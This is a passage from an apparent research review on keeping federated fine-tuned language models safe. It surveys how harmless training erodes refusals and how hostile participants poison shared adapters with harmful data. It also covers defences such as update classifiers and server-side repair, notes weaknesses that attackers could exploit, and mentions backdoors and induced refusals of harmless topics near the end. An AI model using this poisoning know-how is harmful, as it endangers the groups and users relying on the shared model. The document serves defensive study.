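Noh and Baek did not measure whether the shared model learned anything useful from the participants' private data. Even with both protections, the FedAvg model scored below the original model on AdvBench and MT-Bench, and above it only on HHH. The results could look similar if the server's training had erased most of what the model learned from the participants.

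In each round, the participants' training moves the weights in one direction and the server's training moves them in another. Suppose the participants' data would move an adapter weight towards 1 and the server's examples would move it towards 0. If the participants close 20 per cent of the distance to 1 in each round, and the server then closes 30 per cent of the distance to 0, the weight eventually alternates between about 0.45 after the participants' step and 0.32 after the server's. The server's operator wants this if the weight contributes to abusive language, but if it helps the model to answer questions about drug doses, the hospitals lose most of the benefit they joined for.

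The server had considerable influence in this experiment. It trained for 50 steps in a row, while each participant trained for only 25 and averaging then diluted each participant's changes. The server also trained last, and Noh and Baek's scores describe the shared model right after that training, so they probably show it at its safest. A participant that trains its copy further moves it away from that point.

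Participants also take turns, with only five of the 20 training in each round. An average participant therefore waits three rounds, during which the server takes about 200 training steps, before it can reinforce what it taught the model. *Flashback* (2024) describes how a shared model forgets in such conditions, even when the server does no training. Merging can lose some of what each participant contributed, and a different set of participants may overwrite more of it in the next round. Knowledge that only one participant holds, such as how to answer questions about a rare disease, is most at risk.

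Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, studied the same conflict at a single company that fine-tunes models for its customers. A tenth of a customer's examples were harmful. The company alternated between ordinary safety examples, with no constitution, and the customer's data. The more steps it spent on safety examples, the less harmful the model became:

| Steps on safety examples / customer's data | Harmfulness score (lower is better) |
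|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 37.3 |
| 700 / 300 | 42.2 |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0 |
| 300 / 700 | 46.4 |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4 |
| 0 / 1,000 | 51.6 |

Training for only a few steps to save money could therefore make the protection much weaker. In a comparison with equal shares, alternating reduced accuracy on the customer's task by only 0.69 per cent at most. But that task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, which hardly conflicts with safety examples. Answering medical questions about overdoses would conflict with them far more.

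Huang and colleagues then limited how far the weights could move in each turn. When the company trains on safety examples, it minimises

$$f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

Here $f(w)$ is the loss on the safety examples, $w_t$ is the set of weights at the end of the customer's turn, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from them. A matching penalty applies during the customer's turn. Adding these penalties lowered the harmfulness score by up to 6.54 points more than plain alternation did, and reduced accuracy by at most 0.43 per cent.

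A federated server could add the penalty to its own training without anyone's help. This would preserve more of what the participants had taught the model, but it would repair less in each round. The other half of the method would need the participants to cooperate by limiting their own training.

The server and participants can also train in parallel instead of alternating. Augenstein, Hard and colleagues (2022), in *Mixed Federated Learning*, wanted a model at Google to learn from data both in a data centre and on users' devices. They note that a model trained on one dataset and then another tends to forget the first. In their simplest alternative, the server and the participants each train on their own data from the same starting weights, and the server then combines the changes.

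They also had the server calculate the direction in which its own data would move the weights. The server sent this to the participants, who added it to each of their training steps so that learning from their private data also took the server's data into account. In tests on facial images and on language, these methods matched a model trained on all the data in one place. Augenstein and colleagues did not test safety. A drawback of using their methods for safety is that participants would receive a compromise instead of a model that had just finished its safety training.

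*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports that adding too many safety examples can make a model reject harmless questions. The method in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) preserved safety by choosing the fine-tuning examples that changed the model's weights least, but it lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Noh and Baek did not test for needless refusals. Their server trained repeatedly on sensitive questions and, as far as they describe, on nothing else. Mixing in ordinary helpful answers, as Bai and colleagues did, would be an easy precaution.

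The participants could measure the loss themselves. Each would set aside some private examples, test the shared model on them before and after the server's turn, and report only the two scores. The server would have to send out the adapter one extra time, which would be practical for a group of hospitals every ten rounds or so. If the scores dropped sharply after the server's turn, the group could shorten that turn or change the server's examples.

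## Does safety survive fine-tuning by participants who mean no harm?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes within a few dozen training steps. A group of hospitals could therefore use a content filter to remove every harmful example from its data and still end up with a less safe model. Most experiments on this involve one party training one model, so applying their results to averaged models is partly inference.

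### One hundred harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how little harmless data it takes to weaken a model's safety. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each in three versions: the released model, one with extra training on 256 safety examples, and one with extra training on about 10,000. These examples paired harmful requests with plain refusals. The four models with this extra training gave no harmful answers to the HEx-PHI prompts before the test began.

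The harmless data came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. Five passes through 100 examples in batches of 20 take only 25 training steps. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI in per cent, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | Adapter, 100 examples | Adapter, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
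| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The rise from 0 to between 60 and 86 per cent came from training all the weights. Another harmless dataset, Dolly, had a similar effect. Federated training of language models mostly uses LoRA adapters, and training these on 100 examples did far less damage. With 5,000 examples, however, the four models that had started at 0 per cent gave harmful answers to between 17 and 59 per cent of the prompts.

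In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) found even heavier safety losses with adapters. They trained LLaMA2-7B for safety, then fine-tuned it on one of three harmless tasks. Its average attack success rate on three sets of harmful prompts was 66.0 per cent after fine-tuning on 5,000 school mathematics problems, 46.4 per cent after 10,000 programming tasks, and only 6.2 per cent after labelling 5,000 film reviews as positive or negative. Adapters seem to slow the loss without preventing it, and the size of the loss depends heavily on the task.

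Guo and colleagues describe the damage to the models' other abilities as comparatively mild, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama. After 100 examples, Qwen lost three to five points on the general knowledge test MMLU, while Llama lost 14 to 16. After 5,000 examples with all weights in training, Llama scored about 30 per cent or less, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Such harsh training damages the whole model, and a lower learning rate might have preserved more of Llama's refusals. The Qwen results are therefore better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile.

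### Why refusals are easy to lose

According to Guo and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognise a harmful request but disrupts the last step, which turns recognition into a refusal. They decoded the model's internal state layer by layer. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew stronger towards the output, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher.

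Two further results support this explanation. When the researchers made each answer begin with an apology such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, the attack success rate fell from 85.7 to 34.8 per cent for one damaged Llama model and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent for another. After the 100-example test, training on just ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0 per cent, a recovery that would be unlikely if the model had lost its knowledge of what is harmful.

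A third result is weaker than it looks. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing, but almost no computation follows that layer, so the copied activity would largely determine the first word of the answer wherever the fault lay.

How new the data is to the model also seems to matter. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmless questions with human-written answers, and then on the same questions with the model's own answers. Training on the model's own answers reduced safety much less. This fits the earlier suggestion that Noh and Baek's server training helped by moving the shared model back towards its original way of answering.

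Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned a copy of a model on harmful data and recorded how its weights changed to get a "danger direction". When they then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples, its weights drifted steadily in that direction. Its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1, on a scale where higher is safer.

A content filter cannot stop this drift because it checks the text of an example, not the example's effect on a particular model's weights. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematics did the most damage. A recipe with a clear list of steps has this kind of format, but it is harmless under any written policy.

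Choosing training examples by their effect on the weights only partly preserves safety. Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by how strongly they worked against safety and trained Llama on the 100 that did so least. The attack success rate was still 53 to 55 per cent, compared with 63 to 83 per cent for random examples. Examples chosen by a different ranking method gave 62 to 71 per cent.

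### Safety scores vary from run to run

Fraser and colleagues also showed that a single measurement of a fine-tuned model can mislead. They trained adapters for two models on Alpaca and Dolly, using about 14,600 examples from each, and repeated every run with five random seeds (numbers that set, among other things, the order of the examples). They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled.

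In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled either 73 or 82 per cent of the requests (a difference of about 40) after four passes through Dolly, depending only on the seed. Some of the variation arose because models pick their words partly at random, and scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

The rises of 60 points or more in Guo and colleagues' experiment are far too large to be chance. Differences of a few points, such as those between the Qwen adapters after 100 examples, could easily be chance. Noh and Baek's filter raised the safety rate by 8.7 points with FedAvg, about the same as the gap between the two Llama seeds, though their model and test were different. A group that compares two training methods should therefore repeat each run several times.

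### What averaging does to the drift

Averaging dilutes a change that only one participant makes, as in the earlier example of a single adapter weight, but a change that every participant makes survives in full. Suppose participant $k$'s update $u_k$ consists of a part $c$ that all $K$ participants share and a part $e_k$ of its own. For participants with equal amounts of data, the average is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k u_k = c + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k e_k$$

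If the participants' own parts are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. With 25 participants, own parts of size 1 have an average of size about 0.2, while $c$ stays the same size.

Whether averaging protects refusals therefore depends on how much of the drift is shared. The single-party experiments suggest that much of it may be. Random examples from both Alpaca and Dolly weakened refusals, so the effect does not depend on a few unusual examples that only one participant might hold. Ordinary instruction data could also produce a common drift because every request in it gets an answer rather than a refusal. But the gap between mathematics and film reviews in Alssum and colleagues' results shows that participants with different tasks may contribute very unequal amounts of drift.

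In Zhu and colleagues' federated run on clean data alone, the model lost little safety even after 100 rounds of training. It ended about as safe as the model trained with FedDetox, which gave about 17 more harmful answers to the 520 AdvBench prompts than the original model did. But the participants trained adapters by DPO, which also shows the model which answers to avoid. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers might erode refusals more.

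The number of rounds also matters because drift accumulates. In Noh and Baek's simulation, training ran for 50 rounds, and each selected participant took 25 training steps per round. Guo and colleagues' entire 100-example test also took 25 steps.

A shared model could also look safe for a long time and then deteriorate quickly. In Wang and colleagues' run, the safety score fell only from 5 to 4 while the model's drift in the danger direction grew from 0 to 6. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. If averaged models behave the same way, dilution might keep a short run within the safe range but only delay the collapse in a longer one. A server's operator could catch this by testing the merged model on harmful prompts every few rounds, which requires no private data.

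### When participants' data change over time

A hospital's data will change between its first and second years of joint training. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated such changes in *Safe-FCL*, using an 8-billion-weight Llama model and ten participants, three of them hostile. The participants trained adapters on four subjects in turn: physical and public safety, privacy, fraud and deception, and digital security. Training on each subject lasted 100 rounds, with three randomly chosen participants per round.

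After training on each subject, Ma and colleagues tested the shared model on all the subjects so far. The table gives the average percentage of answers that passed a rule-based safety check. Safe-FedLLM is a defence against hostile participants, and the table shows the version that checks individual training steps.

| Training method | After subject 1 | After subject 2 | After subject 3 | After subject 4 |
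|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 46.6 | 59.7 | 45.5 | 53.8 |
| Safe-FedLLM | 84.4 | 90.0 | 56.2 | 90.8 |
| Safe-FCL | 90.4 | 93.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 |

With all seven methods in the comparison, the model became less safe after the third subject and recovered somewhat after the fourth. The average fell partly because the third subject was harder, but the model also got worse on material it had learned earlier. With Safe-FedLLM, the model's score on the first subject fell from 92.1 to 47.6 per cent, then returned to 92.5. A group that tested its model only at the end would have missed a long period in which participants held a much less safe copy.

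Safe-FCL trains a detector to recognise hostile updates and adapts it to each new subject. To keep the detector from forgetting earlier attacks, it blocks changes along the directions that mattered most for recognising them. It also compares every part of a participant's update with past updates, in size and direction, and multiplies that part by

$$g = \exp\left[-\lambda(1-s)D\right]$$

Here $s$ is the participant's safety score from the detector, $D$ is how far this part departs from past behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the rule. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $D$ is 2. A participant with a perfect score of 1 keeps its full influence, while one with a score of 0.5 keeps 37 per cent. A hospital that starts treating a new group of patients can therefore send unusual updates without losing influence, as long as its safety score is 1.

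The comparison with past updates made little difference on the four subjects, where the final score was slightly higher without it, at 92.8 per cent. On a fifth subject that the detector had not trained on, discrimination and interpersonal harm, the comparison raised the score from 88.6 to 95.6 per cent.

Safe-FCL probably does little against drift caused by honest participants. Its detector learns to distinguish hostile updates from ordinary ones, so an honest participant whose data slowly weaken refusals would get a high score and keep its full weight. The method also needs each participant's separate update, which secure aggregation would hide. Three participants were hostile throughout the main experiment, so the dip after the third subject cannot show how much the honest participants' changing data alone would have reduced safety.

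### Personalised and compressed copies

Many participants will want to adapt the finished model to their own work. A clinic might fine-tune its copy on its own letters and notes. Other participants' updates would not dilute the effect of this fine-tuning, so the single-party experiments apply more directly to the clinic's copy than to the shared model. Adapters trained on 5,000 harmless examples had attack success rates of up to 59 or 66 per cent, and personalisation could do similar damage. The film-review result suggests that a clinic may weaken the model's safety much less if it only trains the model to sort messages into two classes.

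The server could send out a small set of safety examples with the model, for participants to use after personalising it. Guo and colleagues needed 50 such examples to restore safety in a model that had trained on 5,000 harmless ones. For the Llama models, this repair left most general-ability scores roughly unchanged, although one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. The clinic should also check that its repaired copy still answers ordinary medical questions.

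Participants may also compress the model themselves. Quantisation does this by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, or 2 gigabytes at 2 bits, so the strongest compression is tempting on a phone. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that 2-bit storage makes models more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit storage.

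Their experiments loaded every model at 4 bits. The copy that trained on its own answers stayed much safer than the one that trained on human-written answers, so 4-bit storage alone does not explain the losses they found. A compressed copy is still a different model from the one the server tested, so each participant should test the version it will run.

### Protecting refusals before training starts

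A server can try to make refusals more durable before the first training round. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) that a stock refusal is easy to overwrite because it has little to do with the request and is unlike the model's other answers. They had a model explain why each request was harmful and used these explanations as training answers. The server can do this with public prompts, so it needs none of the participants' data.

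They then trained each model on 10,000 harmless instructions. With stock refusals, Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 41.9 to 79.8 per cent. With explained refusals, it rose from 35.1 to 60.6 per cent. Explained refusals helped, but the model still answered most harmful requests.

The advantage was smaller when Zhang and colleagues used DPO. Their version of the model Vicuna went from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent, while the ordinary version went from 7.6 to 48.5. Both rose by just over 40 points, so the new training answers made Vicuna safer at the start but did not make its safety last longer.

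### Protecting refusals during training

Participants can also limit the drift while they train. Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of safety as forgetting and borrow methods from continual learning, the study of how models learn new tasks without losing old ones. One of them, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{safe}}(x)\rVert^2$$

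The first term is the usual loss on the participant's examples. In the second term, $h_\theta(x)$ is the internal state of the model being trained, just before it produces words in response to prompt $x$, and $h_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is the same state in the safe model. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the second term keeps the model being trained close to the safe one.

Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores a small set of harmful prompts, along with the safe model's raw scores for each possible next word. During training, it penalises the model for departing from those scores. The table shows results for both methods with LLaMA2-7B on harmless data. It also includes elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety.

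| Method | Attack success after mathematics (%) | Attack success after programming (%) | Mathematics problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 8.7 | 23.8 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.0 |

LwF and DER kept nearly all of the model's safety, with mathematics scores three or four points lower. Both need the participant's private examples, but the participant can run them on its own machine, so the data never has to reach the server. LwF also needs the original safe model. A participant who trains an adapter already has that model if the frozen weights contain the safety training, because switching off the adapter restores it. DER needs some safety examples, which the server would have to send out. Alssum and colleagues used 250 for the mathematics task.

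LwF depends on fairly clean data. When 10 per cent of the mathematics data was harmful, it held the attack success rate to 2.7 per cent, but with 20 per cent harmful data the rate rose to 55.6 per cent. DER kept the rate below 5 per cent even with 30 per cent harmful data. However, in the runs with 10 per cent harmful data, DER refused 14.4 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, while LwF refused 3.0 per cent. A hospital with a good filter might therefore prefer LwF, since its doctors often ask about overdoses and poisons.

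Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, adjust the strength of the penalty to the risk of each batch of examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of a safe reference model, and $s_t$ is an estimate of risk between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, a batch with no apparent risk gets a penalty weight of 0.1 and a very risky one gets 0.9. The estimate can come from a small classifier that reads the model's internal state or from a separate language model that judges the answers. Like LwF, the method needs the private training examples, so participants would have to run it themselves.

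Goel and colleagues report that the adaptive penalty also preserves safety on harmless data, but their main results are for deliberately harmful data. After training on 300 harmful examples, five models had attack success rates of about 97 per cent with plain fine-tuning and between 1.7 and 9.1 per cent with the adaptive penalty. The penalty may protect less when the data are harmless, because an example such as a cooking recipe gets a low risk estimate. The penalty then stays near its minimum while many ordinary examples slowly weaken the model's refusals. LwF avoids this weakness because it applies the same penalty to every example.

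### Scoring examples by their effect on safety

Wang and colleagues propose checking each example before training. Their method calculates how one training step on the example would change the weights, then measures how far this change points in the danger direction and how far towards a safer model. The score is the first measurement minus the second, added up over all the parts of the model that the adapter changes. For example, a part whose change has a component of 0.3 in the danger direction and 0.1 in the safe direction adds 0.2 to the score.

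The server cannot calculate these scores because it has neither the examples nor their separate effects on the weights. But it could find both directions from public data and send them to the participants, who would score their own examples and leave out the riskiest. Scoring an example takes about as much computation as training on it once, which would noticeably increase the load on a phone. Leaving out risky examples may also help only to a limited extent, since the hundred examples that Guo and colleagues rated least harmful still broke the model's safety.

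The danger direction could be more useful to the server as a warning signal. After each round, the server can calculate how far the merged adapter has moved in that direction since training began. This requires only the merged adapter, so the check would work under secure aggregation and without the participants' cooperation. The server would need to test whether the signal is as reliable for an averaged model as for a single one, which it could do by comparing the signal with the model's answers to harmful prompts during training.

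## What happens when some participants are hostile?

A hostile participant can skip the safety filter unnoticed, and Zhu and colleagues did not design FedDetox to stop deliberate attackers. The server therefore has to protect against them, by reducing the influence of suspicious updates before merging them or by retraining the merged model afterwards.

### Three hostile participants in ten

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, present what they call the first study of deliberate attacks on the safety of a language model in federated training. They used the OpenFedLLM software to simulate ten participants with 500 examples each. Seven held ordinary chatbot conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The other three held harmful requests with harmful answers, either from the public dataset BeaverTails or generated by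 a language model. In each of 100 rounds, three randomly chosen participants trained for ten steps.

The starting model was Llama 2 7B before any safety training, so most of what it learned about refusing came from the participants. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench prompts that got a harmless answer, as judged by MD-Judge, a language model that labels answers safe or unsafe. The last three rows show the results of retraining the merged model.

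| | LMSYS-Chat, public harmful data | LMSYS-Chat, generated harmful data | WildChat, public harmful data | WildChat, generated harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile participants | 66.2 | 66.2 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Three hostile, plain averaging | 26.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
| Three hostile, best of six robust methods | 27.9 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Repair with existing safety data | 44.2 | 34.3 | 17.5 | 13.3 |
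| Repair with another model's answers | 84.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 72.5 |
| Repair with the merged model's own answers | 72.9 | 72.7 | 57.7 | 62.1 |

The figures in the paper's abstract do not match its detailed results. The abstract reports that safety fell by up to 70 per cent, but the largest fall in the results is 54.8 points. It reports that existing defences recovered at most 4 per cent. In the results, the robust methods recovered up to 5.8 points by MD-Judge's labels, in a test with 100 participants, and 15 points in one setting by a check for set refusal phrases. The abstract also reports that the repair recovered up to 69 per cent, while the best repair in the results gained 71.7 points in the settings of the table and 80.4 points in an experiment with programming tasks.

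Hostile participants hardly changed the model's helpfulness. With LMSYS-Chat, it scored 4.19 out of 10 on the first questions of MT-Bench without them, and 4.14 or 4.19 with them. A group that checked only whether its model was still useful would not have noticed the attack. Larger groups were no safer when the hostile share stayed at 30 per cent. With 100 participants, the safety rate fell from 54.6 to 9.4 per cent.

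### Why robust aggregation recovered so little

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. In the earlier example, one participant moved an adapter weight to 1.0 and four left it at 0, so the average was 0.2. The median of the five values is 0, and so is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Another rule, Krum, compares whole updates and keeps those closest to the rest.

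These rules rely on harmful updates looking unusual. Ye and colleagues argue that they don't, because training on harmful requests with detailed answers and training on ordinary questions both teach the model to answer directly and in detail. To test this, they set up ten participants with five kinds of data, two of them harmful, and compared how similar the updates were at round 100. The hostile participants' updates did not form a separate cluster, and Krum gave two honest participants a weight of zero.

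The small number of participants per round may also have hurt the robust methods. When three of the ten participants are hostile and the server draws three at random, it picks two or three hostile ones in about 18 per cent of rounds. In those rounds the attackers are a majority and control the median. This would happen less often with more participants in each round.

### Repairing the merged model

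Ye and colleagues recommend repairing the merged model after the last round and leaving the individual updates alone. The server fine-tunes the shared adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some pair harmful requests with harmless answers, and others pair ordinary questions with helpful answers to keep the model helpful. Noh and Baek's server instead trains after every round.

Existing safety data was the least helpful source of examples, while answers from another language model raised the safety rate above that of a model with no hostile participants. The merged model could also write its own examples when the server reminded it that each harmful request was dangerous and asked for a safe response. The success of this method suggests that the damaged model could still produce safe answers when prompted, much as Guo and colleagues found after harmless fine-tuning.

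Some of the gain occurs even without an attack. With WildChat data and no hostile participants, the same repair raised the safety rate from 43.3 to 74.6 per cent. The model had not learned to refuse reliably from the participants' data, and the server's examples provided the missing training. A model that starts with strong safety training has less to gain from these examples.

The experiment with programming tasks gives a first indication of whether repair erases what participants taught the model. Such tasks made up half of the honest participants' data, and Ye and colleagues tested the model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It solved 28 without hostile participants, 24 with them and 29 after the repair that used another model's answers. A difference of five problems is small, but there is no sign that the repair reduced the model's programming skill. Repair might more easily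 erase rare medical knowledge that came from a single hospital.

Robust aggregation added little once the server repaired the model. With LMSYS-Chat and the public harmful data, the safety rate was 84.2 per cent with plain averaging and repair, and between 82.3 and 88.1 per cent with repair and one of the six robust methods.

Like Noh and Baek's server training, the repair works under secure aggregation. Its main weakness is that it happens only after the last round. Until then, every honest participant holds a copy of the unsafe model, and any copy that someone keeps is never repaired.

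### A classifier that reads updates

*Safe-FedLLM*, from January 2026, takes the opposite approach by trying to identify hostile participants from their adapters. Before federated training begins, the server simulates it with honest and hostile participants. The server then trains a small classifier on the labelled updates from the first ten simulated rounds, and the classifier stays fixed after that.

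The classifier looks only at the adapter's $B$ matrices in the model's first layer. It takes the change in these matrices since the participant started training, strings the numbers together into one long list and scales the list to length 1, so that only its direction counts. The probability that the update is harmful is then

$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the scaled list, $a$ holds one learned weight for each number in it, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The classifier is linear, so it amounts to a weighted sum with a cut-off. A score of 0.8 or more counts as harmful.

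The server turns these scores into a security factor $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each participant and merges the updates by

$$W^{(r+1)} = W^{(r)} + \sum_{i} \frac{n_i w_i}{\sum_j n_j w_j}\,\Delta W_i$$

Here $W^{(r)}$ is the shared adapter in round $r$, $\Delta W_i$ is participant $i$'s update and $n_i$ is the size of its dataset. If every factor is 1, this is ordinary FedAvg. If three participants hold equal amounts of data and have factors of 1, 1 and 0.1, the suspicious one gets 5 per cent of the total weight instead of 33 per cent.

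If all three had a factor of 0.1, each would again get a third, because the formula uses only the relative sizes of the factors. The server therefore skips any round in which the average factor is below 0.2. If three of ten participants were hostile, the server would draw all three together about once in 120 rounds.

The method has three versions, which differ in what the classifier reads:

- **The final update.** The classifier scores what the participant sends at the end of its turn, and the server averages the resulting factor over the rounds in which that participant took part.
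- **Every training step.** The classifier checks the adapter after each of the ten steps. The factor is roughly the share of steps that pass, with older rounds counting less.
- **A second adapter.** The participant trains an extra adapter that the server uses only for the check and never merges. If the classifier flags a share $\rho$ of the steps, the factor is $(1-\rho)^7$, so one flagged step in ten cuts it to 0.48 and five cut it to 0.01.

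The experiments followed Ye and colleagues' design but used newer models. The table gives the safety rate on AdvBench, measured by the check for set phrases, when honest participants trained on LMSYS-Chat and hostile ones trained on BeaverTails.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No hostile participants | 90.77 | 97.69 |
| 30% hostile, plain averaging | 51.73 | 60.77 |
| 30% hostile, best robust aggregation | 61.73 | 80.58 |
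| 30% hostile, classifier on the final update | 84.42 | 69.04 |
| 30% hostile, classifier on every step | 88.85 | 70.38 |
| 30% hostile, classifier on a second adapter | 91.92 | 97.88 |

For Llama, the version with a second adapter undid all of the damage, though its lead over training without hostile participants was only six prompts out of 520. When half of the participants were hostile, its safety rate was still 94.04 per cent, because the classifier assesses each participant separately and does not depend on an honest majority.

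The Qwen results are less one-sided. Robust aggregation recovered more than half of the lost safety and beat two of the three versions of the classifier. Those two versions did much better when the harmful data came from a language model, reaching 83 and 93 per cent, so their success depends on the kind of harmful data as well as on the model. Ye and colleagues tested only Llama 2, so the Qwen results also limit what one can conclude from their failed defences.

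When 30 per cent of participants were hostile and the model was Llama, the second-adapter version caught every harmful training step and raised no false alarms. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 600 steps, the number produced in 20 rounds, so they may describe only the early part of training.

### Are harmful updates distinguishable?

Ye and colleagues say harmful updates are hard to distinguish from honest ones, while *Safe-FedLLM* reports that a simple classifier separates them almost perfectly. Both can be right because they used different methods. Ye and colleagues measured how similar whole updates were, without using labels for which ones were harmful. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, so it could learn which numbers in an update help separate harmful from honest ones.

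Suppose an update consists of 1,000 numbers, and harmful training reliably raises one of them while the other 999 vary with each participant's data. A harmful update could then be as similar overall to a harmless one as two harmless updates are to each other. A classifier trained on labelled examples could still learn to identify harmful updates from that one number.

The timing also differs. Ye and colleagues compared updates at round 100, whereas the classifier learned from the first ten rounds, and its precision fell as training went on. Nobody has yet run the classifier on those round-100 updates, so this explanation is still partly an inference.

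A classifier trained on labelled examples may recognise only the kinds of harm those examples contain. *Safe-FedLLM* trained its classifier on data from the same four datasets as the participants' data, though from different parts of them. A real server would have to guess what an attacker's data looked like.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels. Its server examines only the normalisation layers, small parts of the model that rescale the signals passing through it. The server compares each participant's changes to these layers with the typical changes of all participants so far. If the participants in a round fall into two groups, it merges only the updates from the group closer to the typical changes. With 200 participants, up to 40 per cent of them hostile, the resulting model predicted ordinary text better than models trained with six other defences.

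This method would need changes before it could protect a model's refusals. Li and colleagues simulated participants who taught the model wrong words, which harms its predictions in general. Training on harmful answers in fluent English may be harder to detect. LoRA training also usually freezes the normalisation layers, so participants would have to train those too. Li and colleagues also assume that fewer than half of the participants are hostile and that attackers do not imitate honest updates.

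### What the classifier depends on

*Safe-FedLLM* works only if the participants' adapters start from the same random values as the adapters used to train its classifier. Each adapter has two matrices, $A$, which starts at random values, and $B$, which starts at zero, and the model uses only their product. If every entry of $A$ had the opposite sign, the same training would flip the sign of $B$ too, and the model would behave identically. But a classifier that reads only $B$ would get inputs with the opposite sign from those it was trained on. According to the paper, a shared seed may be hard to guarantee in practice. However, a server that sends out the starting adapter can choose the seed itself and train the classifier to match.

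A new base model needs a new classifier, because the same data change different models in different ways. The server's operator would have to simulate hostile training again each time the group switched models.

Drift is harder to deal with because the shared adapter changes every round, so later updates look less and less like those the classifier learned from. The versions that use the final update or every step therefore set each participant's factor in the first 20 rounds and then freeze it. A participant whose data became harmful in round 30 would keep its full weight until the end. The second adapter avoids this problem because its starting point and learning rate stay fixed.

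The second adapter, however, doubled the reported graphics memory from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes, presumably because it ran alongside the main training with its own copy of the frozen model. This would rule it out on phones. It also brings back the problem that made filters inadequate, because participants run the extra training on their own machines. The method therefore depends on trusting a hostile participant to use the same data for both adapters. Only the version that reads the final update relies solely on what participants already send, and it was the weakest of the three for both models in the table.

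Ma and colleagues retested all three versions on the four subjects of their Safe-FCL experiment. The second-adapter version scored 53.4 per cent after the first subject, 7 points above plain averaging, and 90.6, 80.5 and 92.1 per cent after the next three. The final-update version never exceeded 74.5 per cent. Ma and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned the older one as carefully, but the low first score shows that its success does not automatically carry over to new data. Safe-FCL also bases its safety score on training runs separate from the updates it merges, so it depends on participants' honesty in the same way.

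All of these screening methods conflict with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. A group of hospitals would have to decide whether it worries more about a prying server or a hostile member. As a compromise, the hospitals could apply secure aggregation within small groups and let the server screen each group's total. The server would then have to discard a whole group's total to exclude one hostile member, and the classifier would need to be trained on group totals.

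### Behaviour that ordinary tests miss

A hostile participant may also want the model to behave normally in most conversations and differently in a few. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) found that such hidden behaviour could survive later safety training in a small model that several parties had trained together. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) reports that a model can learn to refuse harmless questions on chosen subjects while its general safety and helpfulness scores stay high.

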